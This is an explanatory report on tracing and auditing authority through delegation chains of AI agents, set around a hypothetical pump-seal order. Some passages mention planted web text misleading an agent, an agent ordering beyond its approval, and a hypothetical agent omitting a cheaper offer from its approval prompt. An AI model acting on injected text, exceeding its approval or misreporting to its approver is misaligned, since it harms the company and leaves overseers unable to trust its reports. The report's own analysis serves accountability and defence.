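Liu, Yu and Jiang tested this on 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and ran each one 20 times. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had more than one source of authority. This suggests that a plain list won't always be enough, though it doesn't show how common such agents are in real companies. In all 500 runs, a verifier could check the revocation results from signed records. In 320 cases, the rule also kept a shared agent active when the simpler method would have disabled it, though this follows directly from the rule's definition.

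The rule works only if one surviving path is enough. If Harbor requires both Dana's request and Omar's approval, losing either should end T's authority, and VERA would need a different formula. The surviving path also has to permit the specific order. The stock agent's permission might cover routine restocking but not Dana's seals, so each order's record still has to name the delegation T relied on.

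In their survey, Zhou and Zhang place VERA among systems that track whether a grant is still valid, and AIP and CAPMAS among those that put limits in a credential. A company with shared agents would probably need both types, because a signed limit doesn't show whether anyone has since withdrawn the delegation.

Even a complete network of delegations would omit the influence of S's search results. Patil lists influence without a formal delegation as an open problem.

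### One agent that nobody can verify

Suppose the purchasing agent gives the order to B, an outside broker's agent, and B passes it to T. Each agent signs its handoff, but East can't find a public key for B.

| Step | What East can establish |
|---|---|
| Dana authorizes the purchasing agent | Verified |
| The purchasing agent delegates to B | Verified, because the purchasing agent signed it |
| B delegates to T | Unverified |
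| T places the order | T's signature is valid, but its authority is unproven |

If T delegated to five more agents with valid signatures, they couldn't prove their authority either, because it would all depend on B's handoff. AIP has an error code for an identity that a service can't look up, so East would refuse the order. In HDP, a bad signature on one hop also invalidates every later hop, because each signature covers all the hops before it.

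If the delegation used a macaroon instead, B could pass it to T without having a key of its own. East would accept an order within the limits without knowing that B existed, so B would be missing from the record.

Harbor could avoid the problem by having the purchasing agent delegate directly to T and using B only for advice. If B has to pass on the authority, Harbor could check B in some other way and issue T a new token signed by Harbor. East could then verify the new token, but it would have to rely on Harbor's account of what happened at B.

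An investigator should still keep the valid signatures from a broken chain. T's signature is good evidence that T placed the order, even if nobody can show that T had permission. As with expired keys, a check in January may also fail only because the broker has since deleted B's public key.

### Compared with server-issued chains

| | Server-issued chain | Macaroon | Chain with agents' signatures |
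|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation | The server can refuse new tokens, but old ones may work until they expire | The issuing service can reject the identifier immediately | Short expiry times, or revocation lists that services have to fetch |
| Size | About 500 to 1,000 bytes per hop with delegation_chain | The text of each restriction and one signature | 340 to 380 bytes per hop in AIP |
| Keys | Mainly the server's | A root key that only the issuing service should have | One for each agent, plus old public keys for audits |
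| What an outsider can check | That the server signed the record | Nothing, without the root key | Each agent's signature, if the outsider has the right public keys |

Revocation is the main weakness of chains that agents sign themselves. AIP relies on tokens that last less than an hour, and its reference software doesn't check revocation lists, so a revoked token would keep working until it expired. The same is true of an OAuth token at a service that never checks for revocation, but a service that can reach an authorization server could check there.

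A macaroon is probably enough for orders that only East needs to check, and it is the simplest way to send East the €2,000 limit. Signatures from Harbor's agents would be better evidence in a dispute between the two companies, because East couldn't have produced them without Harbor's keys. But Harbor would then have to protect a private key for every agent, including subagents that exist for only a few minutes.

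When agents delegate without a server, there is also no server copy of the handoff. The only complete chain may be in the token that T shows East at 10:12, and East doesn't need that token after the order goes through. For the accountant to verify the signatures in January, East would have to archive the token, and Harbor would have to keep the public keys that were valid that morning.

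## Reconstructing the chain of authority afterward

Even if East archived T's token and Harbor kept the old public keys, the accountant who looks into the €1,930 order in January has only part of the evidence. Dana's request is in Harbor's chat software, Omar's approval is in its approval service, and the order is in East's database. Reconstruction means answering the four questions from these stored records, without relying on the agent's own account. T may be able to describe what it did that morning, but an agent that misread an approval could easily misreport it too.

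### Who keeps which records

Kühlewind and Birkholz, whose draft introduced authorization transition records, want each party to record its own part of a task, so that nobody has to trust a single observer. Their architecture has four types of record:

| Record | Contents | Example at Harbor |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, approvals, refusals and other conversation | Dana asks for seals |
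| Delegation | Who passed authority to whom, with its scope and limits | The purchasing agent gives T the ordering |
| Action | A call to a tool or service | T's order with East |
| Authorization transition | A change in what an agent may do | T gains permission to order |

A trace identifier and a parent reference link the records. The trace identifier is a number shared by all records of one task, and the parent reference is the number of the earlier event that led to the current one. Agents and services pass both along with each request, for example in web request headers, so no central system has to match the records as they arrive.

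For the order of seals, the records might be:

| No. | Time | Written by | Event | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00 | Harbor's chat software | Dana asks for pump seals, at most €2,000 | None |
| 2 | 10:02 | Purchasing agent | S gets the supplier search | 1 |
| 3 | 10:02 | Purchasing agent | T gets the ordering | 1 |
| 4 | 10:07 | Harbor's approval service | Omar approves 40 seals from North for €1,850 | 3 |
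| 5 | 10:07 | Harbor's permission system | T may place orders up to €2,000 until 10:30 | 4 |
| 6 | 10:12 | East | T orders 40 seals for €1,930 | 3 |

In the draft's examples, each record has only one parent. Record 6's parent is the job T received, so tracing the parents back from the order leads to Dana's request but misses Omar's approval. If the parent were the approval instead, the path would include Omar, but the order would seem to result from an approval that didn't cover it. Either way, the investigator also has to search by trace identifier and compare the records' contents.

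The draft is unclear about who writes an action record. In its overview, agents write action records and services write service records. In its later list of record types, there are no service records, and an action record comes from the point where the action took effect, which for the seals is East. The sample action record names the agent and the user, but not the record's writer. An investigator needs to know who wrote it, because a record of T's order is much weaker evidence if it comes from T than if it comes from East.

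### Attestation and transparency logs

Record 4 is good evidence only if Harbor's approval service produced it, and did so at about 10:07. The architecture has an optional mechanism for verifying the source and another for verifying the time.

Attestation shows where a record came from. In its weakest form, the agent or service signs the record. In a stronger form, called remote attestation, the computer also supplies evidence about the software it is running, and a separate verifier checks that evidence against expected values. If an intruder wrote a false approval directly into Harbor's database, the approval would have no attestation from the approval service. A system can also record that it had no such evidence, which the draft describes as relevant to an audit.

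A transparency log is an append-only register that issues a receipt for each record it accepts. After that, nobody can deny that the record existed or change it without being detected. Suppose someone at Harbor noticed the mismatch on 3 November, wrote an approval for East at €1,930, and backdated it to 10:07 on 2 November. With access to the right key, this person could give it a valid signature, but the receipt would show that it was registered on 3 November. Harbor would have to explain the one-day delay, which could be innocent because the draft lets a system wait to register a record until it has a network connection.

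Neither mechanism shows that a record is true. If a bug made the approval service write "East" when Omar had clicked "North", the false record could still have a valid attestation and a prompt receipt. Kühlewind and Birkholz also don't assume that a single verifier or log is enough. A company that wants protection against a compromised log has to register its records with several logs and check that they agree.

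### A token with the agent as its subject

The draft's sample access token shows how easily an investigator could misread the evidence. According to the text, a human user is the subject ("sub") of every token issued for the task. The sample includes these lines:

```
"sub": "agent-42",
"audit": {
  "trace_id": "trace-abc",
  "delegation_chain": ["user-123", "agent-42"]
}
```

Here the "sub" claim identifies the agent. An investigator who took it to identify the principal would conclude that agent-42 had acted for itself, as a scheduled agent might, when it was working for user-123. According to the text, the signed chain is in the "act" claim, but the sample has no such claim, and the user appears only in the audit list.

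This "delegation_chain" list starts with the user, but the field of the same name in the OAuth draft on delegation chains starts with the most recent handoff. Anyone who confused the two would reverse the direction in which authority passed. The sample's dates are also inconsistent, since the token expires in May 2024 and the authorization inside it expires in May 2026.

Kühlewind and Birkholz describe the names and encodings as placeholders, so these are probably slips that a later version will fix. Companies will still have tokens from servers that follow different conventions, and an investigator will have to find out which convention applied at the time.

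### From the order back to the request

The investigation starts with the service's record, because the service saw the request itself and not just the agent's description of it:

1. Find the service's record of the action. Note the time, the terms, the credential and the trace identifier.
2. Read the credential under the conventions of the server that issued it, to identify the agent and the person it acted for.
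3. Follow the parent reference to the delegation that gave the agent its job, and compare it with the credential.
4. Repeat until the path reaches a person's request or a record is missing.
5. Replay the authorization transitions up to the time of the action.
6. Collect every approval with the same trace identifier, and compare its terms with the action.
7. Read the other records with that identifier, in case an agent off the path influenced the action.
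8. For each answer, note who wrote the records behind it, whether they have attestations, and when somebody registered them.

For the seals, assuming that T's token lists both agents, the accountant would find:

| Step | Finding |
|---|---|
| 1 | East took an order for 40 seals at €1,930 at 10:12 |
| 2 | The token is for Dana, with T as the current actor and the purchasing agent before it |
| 3 | The purchasing agent gave T the ordering at 10:02, which fits the token |
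| 4 | Dana asked for seals at 10:00 |
| 5 | T could place orders up to €2,000, and nobody had revoked this |
| 6 | The only approval is for North at €1,850 |
| 7 | S searched for suppliers and may have suggested East |
| 8 | The purchasing agent wrote records 2 and 3, and the token supports only record 3 |

T therefore acted for Dana on Harbor's business. It had permission for an order of this size, but no one had approved this particular order. Authority passed from Dana to the purchasing agent and then to T.

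Without step 8, the accountant could end up trusting an agent after all. The purchasing agent, one of the programs under investigation, wrote the record of T's delegation. The accountant can rely on record 3 because East's authorization server named the same two agents in the token. Nothing comparable supports record 2, so the only evidence of S's part in the order is what the purchasing agent recorded.

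### Removing one record at a time

Without record 3, T's delegation, the accountant may be unable to answer the fourth question. East's record refers to a parent record that no longer exists. The trace identifier still shows that the order and Dana's request belong to the same task, but not how T got its authority. If the token names the purchasing agent, the accountant can recover the route. If it names only Dana and T, the job could have come to T from the purchasing agent, from S or from Dana herself.

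Without record 4, Omar's approval, an accountant can't reliably answer the third question and could easily overlook the problem. Record 5 still shows that T gained permission because of an approval by Omar, so a hurried accountant would probably conclude that Omar had approved the order. The terms that would contradict this were in record 4.

If record 5 were missing as well, the accountant couldn't tell whether Omar had never approved anything or Harbor had lost the evidence. Nian and colleagues consider this ambiguity an open problem and suggest that systems may need to mark the beginning and end of each phase of a task. Harbor's approval service could write one entry when it asks Omar for approval and another when the request closes, even if he never answers. A request with no closing entry would then suggest a lost record.

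The second and third questions compare the order with something else, so they need East's entry, record 6. Without it, the only description of the order might come from T. If T had logged "40 seals, North, €1,850", the order would appear to match Omar's approval. East's invoice could expose the error but wouldn't show which agent had placed the order. The chain from Dana to T would still be complete, but it would show only that T could have ordered the seals.

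### What ordinary logs leave out

*Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference such links make. The researchers ran business tasks with teams of three to eleven agents, in which one legitimate participant introduced something misleading, such as a false description of its own service. When a run ended in harm, an AI model tried to name the agent responsible, once using only the records that the agents' communication protocol normally produces, and once using those records plus links showing which participant the system had selected, who had received each message, who had relied on it, and what had happened as a result.

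The score, called F1, combines the share of culprits that the model found with the share of its accusations that were correct:

| Protocol | Ordinary records | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | 20.0% | 100.0% |
| Agent Network Protocol (ANP) | 0.0% | 93.9% |
| Bot Coordination Service (BCS) | 69.0% | 92.6% |
| Average | 29.7% | 95.5% |

ANP's records were good evidence of who had authenticated and which function they had called, but not of which agent had used the result. BCS did better because all its messages pass through a central coordinator, but it scored only 11.1% when the problem was a participant with a misleading identity. Its records showed that the participant belonged to the session, but not how it had been chosen or whether it was authorized for its role.

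An investigator could hope for 95.5% if the records were complete and honest. The researchers excluded stolen credentials, collusion and compromised infrastructure, and their own test system collected the extra links. Several of them work at Ant Group, which makes BCS. They also asked which agent had caused the harm, not whose authority it had used. T caused the order from East whether or not anyone had authorized it.

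Finding the exact mistake is harder than finding the agent that made it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, who collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and had experts mark what went wrong. The best automated method named the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2%. At Harbor, an investigator might blame T without knowing whether the trouble began with S's search, the purchasing agent's instructions or T's choice of supplier. Newer models may do better than the 2025 methods, but the ANP result suggests that a better model can't recover links that nobody recorded.

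Checkpoints placed in front of an agent's tools have a similar gap. Nian and colleagues describe one, called Aegis, that works with 14 agent frameworks and adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each call. Its signed records include each call's full arguments, result and policy decision, but they identify only the agent that made the call and its session, not the full chain of delegation above that agent.

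*AUDITA* (2026) proposes that each message between agents list the earlier messages it relied on, which ordinary agent logs don't record. The purchasing agent's instruction to T could then cite S's search result, so S would appear on the path to the order. But if agents write these lists themselves, an agent misled by planted text might omit the message that contained it. Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle, since a signed message takes 393 bytes and a complete incident takes 118 KB.

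### When only the result survives

When people copy agents' work into emails, reports and ticketing systems, the information about who produced it is often lost. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) describes a method for such cases. Each agent's secret key adds a slight statistical bias to its model's word choices. An auditor with a registry of the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which part of the text.

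Nian and colleagues report that the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly in tests on teams of four to six agents. When they removed all agent identifiers, its score for naming agents was only 21.5% to 24.5%. That score is hard to interpret because random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, yet the comparison methods scored 0% to 4%.

The method also can't be added after an incident, because the bias has to be in the text from the start. An order for 40 seals is probably too short to contain a usable signal. Even a perfect result would show only who wrote the text, not whether anyone had authorized them to write it or whether it complied with a policy.

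### Records of things that didn't happen

A complete set of records can still be wrong. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) reports three failures on one company's production platform, none of which involved an attacker. In the clearest case, users entered a shared workspace that was supposed to limit what they could access. The step that applied the limits sometimes failed, but the software still reported success, so the audit record showed a delegation that had never taken effect. Users kept working without the limits they thought they had.

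In another case, a gateway couldn't connect a session to its workspace and silently fell back to wider, global access. In the third, add-on components built from unverified software could still present valid credentials, so the record of a component's identity didn't prove that its software had been verified. The engineers fixed the first two by making the whole request fail if the limits weren't applied.

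These three bugs show that an investigator shouldn't treat a delegation record as proof that the delegation worked, although bugs on one platform don't show how common such failures are. Harbor's permission system could write record 5 and then fail to pass the €2,000 limit on to anything that enforces it. To detect this, the investigator needs evidence from where the limit is enforced, such as a refused order.

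Shared keys cause a different problem. Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, built a prototype for passing authority between agents, and it rejected 14 of 15 attacks. In a separate experiment, an authorized intermediary was one of several parties that held the secret key protecting the evidence of authority, so it could change the authority and still produce valid evidence. If Harbor's agents shared such a key, the purchasing agent could raise T's limit to €20,000, and an investigator who checked the evidence in January would find nothing wrong.

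A stolen or shared credential breaks the procedure at step 2. In the PocketOS incident, the token that the coding agent found could have led an investigator to the wrong person. Trace identifiers don't solve this problem, because they aren't secret. An intruder with Harbor's API key could place an order under an identifier copied from an old log, and East would file it with Dana's seals. The best clue might be an order that appears in East's records but not in Harbor's. If Harbor logs every call its agents make, that order probably came from somewhere else.

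That comparison requires both companies' logs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it a "broken attribution chain" when each organization has recorded its own agents properly but nobody can join the records. Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a traveler who asks an agent for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be canceled. The request passed through a booking agency's agent and then an airline's. To claim a refund, the traveler has to show which of the three agents went wrong, and two of them belong to companies that might have to pay. *Risks and Controls* recommends that organizations keep and sign their own logs and use a shared identity system so that an auditor can join the logs.

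### Refusal and collusion

Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture can't handle a service that refuses to record what happened. If East kept no entry for the order, Harbor could produce a flawless history of everything up to 10:12 and still have no independent record of the order. Harbor could make record-keeping a condition of doing business with East, but only before the dispute.

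The architecture also fails if the operators in every role collude. The danger is greater when one company fills several roles. Harbor runs the chat software, the approval service and the permission system, so one dishonest administrator might be able to write a consistent false history in all three. The draft permits combined roles but calls for either an independent recorder or registration with a transparency log. Registration prevents later changes, but it doesn't help if the administrator registers the false version first. The investigator should therefore find out who ran each system before counting matching records as separate evidence.

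The draft also describes a cheaper option, in which each agent keeps its own store of records and sends copies to the other agent's store. The other company then already has a copy if a dispute arises. But the same party runs both the agent and its store, so an outsider has to trust that party more than if the store were independent.

The third limit is that the architecture doesn't address whether the AI model behind an agent has the right aims. The records can show that T ordered from the wrong supplier without showing why.

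### The privacy cost of a shared identifier

A trace identifier lets anyone who obtains records from two companies match them, including people with no legitimate reason to. Suppose Dana asks an agent to plan a trip, and as part of that one task it contacts an airline, a hotel, and a clinic about her medication. All three would store the same identifier. If a data broker obtained both the clinic's and the airline's logs, it could connect her medical needs with her flight.

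A new identifier for each task would limit the linking to that trip. But the draft's audit information also includes the delegation chain, which begins with an identifier for the user. If that identifier stayed the same, it would link all of Dana's tasks. Flanagan's concern about linking also covers the information that services exchange to establish trust in an agent, which could identify its user too.

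Companies are also at risk. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out in their draft that the identifiers reveal roughly how large a task is, who took part earlier, and how the work was divided. They note that people already use similar tracing data to profile accounts and plan attacks.

It suggests several remedies, all of which make a later investigation harder:

| Remedy | What the service receives | What an investigator needs later |
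|---|---|---|
| A different identifier for each service | A number that no other company has | Harbor's table of matching numbers |
| An encrypted identifier | Text that only a chosen auditor can read | That auditor's key |
| An opaque reference at the company's border | One reference in place of the names in the chain | Harbor's table of references |
| A hash in place of content | A fingerprint of a prompt or a result | The original content |

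The draft recommends per-service identifiers where nobody needs to link the records. But nobody knows at 10:12 which orders will be disputed, so Harbor would have to keep the matching numbers for all of them. East would depend on Harbor to produce the right ones.

An encrypted identifier is better evidence because East already has it and Harbor can't change it afterward. But Harbor has to choose the auditor in advance, and a court might prefer a different one. The encryption also has to give a different result each time, or services could match the encrypted text as easily as the original number.

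Opaque references seem the best fit for Harbor and East, because one reference would hide both the names and the number of Harbor's subagents. Only Harbor would have the table, but it could also send a hash of the full chain, made the same way as the one for Dana's name, so that it couldn't substitute a different chain later.

Hashes also protect the content of conversations. A transparency log might store only the hash of Dana's request, while Harbor keeps the text and can delete it later. After a deletion, the hash proves that some text existed but not what it was. A short entry such as "approved" should be hashed together with a random number, because otherwise someone could guess the entry and confirm it by comparing hashes. Each registration still reveals that something happened at that moment, so an observer of the log might be able to count Harbor's purchases. Harbor could register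 one hash for each hour's records, but then the receipts would no longer show whether Omar's approval existed before 10:12.

These remedies protect consumers less well than companies. Harbor can keep its own tables, but Dana would probably have to leave hers with her agent's vendor, which would then have the complete history that the clinic, the airline and the hotel lack.

### The debate at the IETF

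In May 2026, Kühlewind, Birkholz and Microsoft's Pam Dingle asked the IETF for a session on forming a working group called AUDIT. Its proposed charter covered an architecture, formats for audit records, extensions to existing protocols and advice on deployment, but not rules about what companies must audit.

Kühlewind's request listed six areas of overlap with work that other groups are already doing, including OAuth, the identity of software, remote attestation and transparency logs. Birkholz (2026), in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, passed on a comment by Thomas Fossati of the engineering organization Linaro, who called the overlap "both good and bad" and recommended showing the proposal to the groups concerned. The overlap is presumably good because the architecture can reuse existing standards. But the architecture also depends on several unfinished drafts,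 and a change to one could require changes to the audit records.

Sweeney, an engineer at cred.ninja, raised a more practical gap on the mailing list for software identity. The draft bases authority and delegation on OAuth, but many systems use cookies, API keys or custom session tokens. Sweeney asked for guidance on how to connect a chain when one of its steps uses one of these instead. The proposed headers could carry a trace identifier alongside a cookie, so the records would still match. But a cookie from Dana's browser has no field for T, and unless Harbor signed the header, East couldn't confirm the name in it.

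The IETF declined the request on 6 July, and the entry in Kühlewind's document history gives no reason. The session took place at the November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda excluded presentations of particular solutions and set aside half an hour for open discussion of the group's scope and charter. The agenda also included a talk on privacy and on the difference between logging and auditing, and use cases from consumer services, company cloud systems, and audio and text conversations. The IETF doesn't appear to have published minutes or a decision by early December.

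## From authorization to responsibility

Suppose the accountant's reconstruction succeeds completely. Harbor and East kept every record, the signatures are valid, and all four questions about the €1,930 order have answers. Harbor's finance director then asks who has to answer for the order. It is tempting to think that a complete record settles this too:

1. The record names the human from whom the agent's authority descended.
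2. That human could foresee the action.
3. Whoever authorizes a foreseeable action answers for it.
4. Therefore, the human in the record answers for the action.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is weaker than it looks. It puts one human among those who answer for the action, but doesn't rule out the agent's vendor, the IT department or Harbor itself. The premises also have problems of their own, which three cases bring out:

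| Case | What happens |
|---|---|
| Broad grant | In March, Omar clicks "always allow orders up to €2,000". In November, T orders seals from East under that rule. |
| Rushed approval | T shows Omar the order from East for €1,930. It is his sixtieth prompt of the day, and he approves it in half a second. |
| Three firms | Harbor's purchasing agent asks a broker's agent to get the seals delivered by Friday. The broker's agent passes the delivery to a freight company's agent, which books a €900 flight. |

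### Naming the human

For the broad grant, the record leads to Omar and his click in March. But somebody else set Omar's spending limit, and that person's authority came from Harbor's board. The premise therefore needs a rule for how far back to trace authority. Stopping at the last human who made a decision about the agent seems sensible, but Harbor can't derive that rule from the record.

Omar obviously gave the rushed approval, unless he had lent T his password, in which case T could have approved its own order. Members of the OpenID Foundation (2026) report similar credential sharing at private equity firms, where AI assistants had access to email and shared documents. Requiring Omar to sign approvals with a key that T couldn't use would leave much less doubt about who had approved the order.

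When three firms are involved, the freight company's log may list only the broker. Even a perfect chain could lead to the wrong person. If the broker's agent charged the €900 flight to the broker's own account, the authority to spend the money came from someone at the broker, although Dana started the task. In that case the task has two humans at the top, while the premise assumes only one.

### Foreseeing the action

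Whether Omar could foresee the November order depends on how specifically we describe it. In March he could foresee that T would buy parts from some supplier for less than €2,000. He could not foresee that T would order 40 pump seals from East, and even less that planted text on a web page would cause the order. Any action within a grant can be made foreseeable or unforeseeable by describing it more loosely or more exactly.

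A fairer test describes the action by whatever made it objectionable. If T overpaid, Omar could have foreseen that an agent with a €2,000 limit might overpay. If planted text misled S, Harbor's security engineers were probably better placed than Omar to foresee it, but they hadn't authorized any orders.

The rushed approval passes this test easily if the prompt included the supplier and the price. The test is what Omar could foresee, not what he did foresee, so it doesn't matter that he spent only half a second on the approval. That seems harsh, given the evidence that people who see many prompts stop reading them. NIST compares the problem to attacks in which a criminal sends sign-in prompts until the victim approves one, and warns that habitual approval undermines the accountability that approval was supposed to provide. One remedy it mentions is a "flight plan", which a person approves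 once for a series of actions. Omar would have fewer prompts to read, but one broad grant would replace his sixty rushed approvals, and he would know less about each order.

In the case of the three firms, Dana could foresee that someone would carry the seals. The broker's staff could foresee that their agent would choose a carrier, and the freight company's staff could foresee that their agent would sell flights. Perhaps nobody could have foreseen that €1,930 worth of seals would go on a €900 flight, because no one at any of the firms saw both figures.

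### Answering for what one authorized

The last premise is too broad. A manager who gives employees the keys to a van can foresee that one of them will eventually have an accident, but we don't usually expect the manager to pay for it. The premise is also too narrow, because employers often have to pay for their employees' careless acts without having authorized them.

Omar was careless in the rushed case and can reasonably be asked to explain himself. Whoever decided that he should make sixty such decisions a day can be asked too, since that person could foresee careless approvals at least as well as Omar could foresee a bad order.

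Law and contracts may assign responsibility among the three firms regardless of what each foresaw. Under US agency law, someone who appoints a subagent is normally responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. If a court applied that rule here, the broker would be responsible to Harbor for the flight and could then try to recover its loss from the freight company.

So the record supplies facts, and a law, a contract or a company policy determines who is responsible given those facts. The same record can lead to different answers under different rules, or when the question is "who must pay East?" rather than "who at Harbor made the mistake?"

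### Actual and apparent authority

The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), from the American Law Institute, summarizes US case law on people who act for others. American courts often follow it, although it is not a statute. Two of its definitions explain why Harbor might have to pay for an order that its own records list as unauthorized.

Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated to it, that the principal wants the act. Under section 2.03, an agent has apparent authority if the other party reasonably believes the agent has authority and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did.

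A legal agent has to be a person. A comment in the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so T is not a legal agent, even though engineers may call it an agent. The definitions apply directly to Dana and Omar, but only by analogy to T.

Suppose T were an employee called Tom and a US state's law governed the sale. Tom knows that Omar approved North at €1,850 and knows Harbor's rule about approvals. He can't reasonably believe that Harbor wants him to order from East, and therefore has no actual authority to do so.

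East knows none of this. Harbor gave Tom a working credential, and East's system put no limit on the amount. Suppose Harbor also paid for several earlier orders that arrived the same way. Because of Harbor's own conduct, East reasonably believes that Tom can order seals. Tom therefore has apparent authority, and Harbor owes East €1,930. Tom would not have apparent authority if East's only evidence were his word, because an agent can't create it just by claiming to have it.

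A limit in the token could protect Harbor against East much better than a limit in Harbor's internal policy, which does little. If the token had named North as the only supplier, East could hardly have believed that the order was proper. Most of the records that affect Harbor's liability to East are ones East could see at 10:12.

The same reasoning applies if an administrator revokes T's permission at 10:10. Under section 3.11, ending actual authority doesn't automatically end apparent authority, which lasts until the other party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority. East probably can't hold Harbor to the order if it learned of the revocation at 10:11, but it probably can if it learned at 10:14.

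Harbor's conduct afterward matters too. If Omar learned about the order on 3 November and knowingly kept the seals for Harbor, a court could treat this as ratification, which makes an unauthorized act binding after the fact. The record should give the actual date of his decision, 3 November, so that no one mistakes it for approval given before the order went out.

### Electronic agents in contract law

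The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that can start an action or respond to a message without a person reviewing it. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or what the resulting terms were. An electronic agent can also form a contract with an individual.

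Harbor therefore can't escape the sale just because no human reviewed the order. But section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to other law, and it doesn't determine which person at Harbor should be responsible for a bad purchase. The official commentary to the Act treats an electronic agent as a tool and generally holds its user responsible for the results. The drafters anticipated that software might learn and act more autonomously, and left courts room to take account of that.

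Harbor would have a better defense if an intruder had placed the order with a stolen key. Under section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. Either side can use any kind of evidence to show whether it was, including evidence of how well a security procedure worked. A record showing that only T could have used the credential would help East. If the record showed forty programs sharing one API key, Harbor could more easily argue that the order might not be its own. Careless security might still count against Harbor in other ways.

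*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian case, gives some idea of how a tribunal might treat a program that contradicts its owner's rules. The airline's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, but a page on the airline's website had the opposite rule. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. The decision was about negligent misrepresentation, not agency or contract formation, so it's only indirect support. Still, having the correct policy elsewhere on its website did not protect the airline from liability for what the chatbot told the customer.

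### The moral crumple zone

Harbor may owe East the money and still blame Omar internally. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how a person can be blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and its builders.

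One of Elish's cases is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a control-room light indicated only that the system had sent the signal to close it, so the operators believed it was closed. Much of the blame still fell on them.

Approval logs could make this kind of blame easier to assign. The rushed approval produces an entry with Omar's name and the exact time. No comparable entry records who decided to send him sixty prompts a day, who chose what each prompt displays, or who at the vendor chose the model. Anyone who searches the log for a responsible human will find Omar, because the software was designed to put his name there. A company could add an approval step mainly so that there is always someone to blame.

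But Omar can also use the same log to defend himself, provided it kept the prompt and the number of prompts he had already answered that day. SpruceID, an identity company that commented on NIST's concept paper, recommends that requests to a human approver be understandable out of context, so that people can review and audit them later. Such a request would help Omar decide and help a later reader judge what he knew.

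I think this reply succeeds only if Harbor stores more than the prompt. To show what Omar was not told, an investigator has to compare the prompt with the information the software had at the time. Suppose S had found that North had 40 seals in stock for €1,850, and T left this out when it asked Omar to approve East. The prompt would look complete until the investigator compared it with S's search results, which would show the cheaper offer.

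Harbor also controls the log and may prefer not to keep evidence that its prompts were bad. Omar could receive a copy of each prompt he answers, much as a consumer can receive a consent receipt. He would have some evidence of his own if Harbor's log showed only his name and "approved".

### What official texts require

Neither the EU AI Act's articles on logs and oversight nor NIST's concept paper requires anyone to record a delegation chain. They also have little to offer on the other three questions:

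| Text | Principal | Permission | Human approval | Delegation chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12, most high-risk systems | No duty | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Article 12, remote biometric identification | No duty | No duty | The log must identify who verified a result | No duty |
| Article 14 | No duty | No duty | People must be able to override or stop the system, but the article doesn't require a record of it | No duty |
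| Articles 19 and 26 | No duty | Police need authorization for some biometric searches | Deployers must assign competent overseers | No duty |
| NIST concept paper | Questions only | Questions only | Questions only | Questions only |

The AI Act's duties in this table apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or policing, so they would not normally cover an agent that orders pump seals.

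According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article doesn't mention whose authority the system acted under.

It lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification (recognizing people at a distance, for example from camera footage). Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, makes a similar distinction in its guide to records, which has one heading on what a record "can" generally contain and another on what a record for remote biometric identification "should" contain.

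The European Commission's *Article 14* page states that nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it treats two checks as disproportionate. Article 12 refers to the people who verify results under this rule, so it's unclear whom the log must name when the waiver applies. Even when two people verify a match, Article 12 doesn't explicitly require the log to include what each decided or how long they took.

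Article 14 requires high-risk systems generally to be designed so that overseers can understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. That would apply to Omar's sixtieth approval if T were a high-risk system, but the article wouldn't require Harbor to log how many prompts he had answered.

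The European Commission's *Article 26* page adds duties for deployers, the organizations that use a system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This duty offers some protection against a moral crumple zone, because an organization that gives its reviewer sixty rushed decisions a day may have failed to support that person. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that companies often offer an organizational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends recording the named reviewer, their authority to decide, what triggers an intervention, and where problems are escalated, though Article 26 itself doesn't list these fields.

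Deployers must keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers, which develop the systems, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. If the rule covered Harbor's order of 2 November, and six months were an appropriate period, Harbor could delete the log in early May.

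Article 26 comes closest to requiring an authorization record in its rules for police. Police generally need authorization from a judge or an administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours, to use an AI system to search recorded footage for a particular suspect. They must document each use in the police file. These records can show who allowed the police to use the system, but not how authority passed through software agents.

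None of these four articles applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them without changing their wording:

| High-risk system | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

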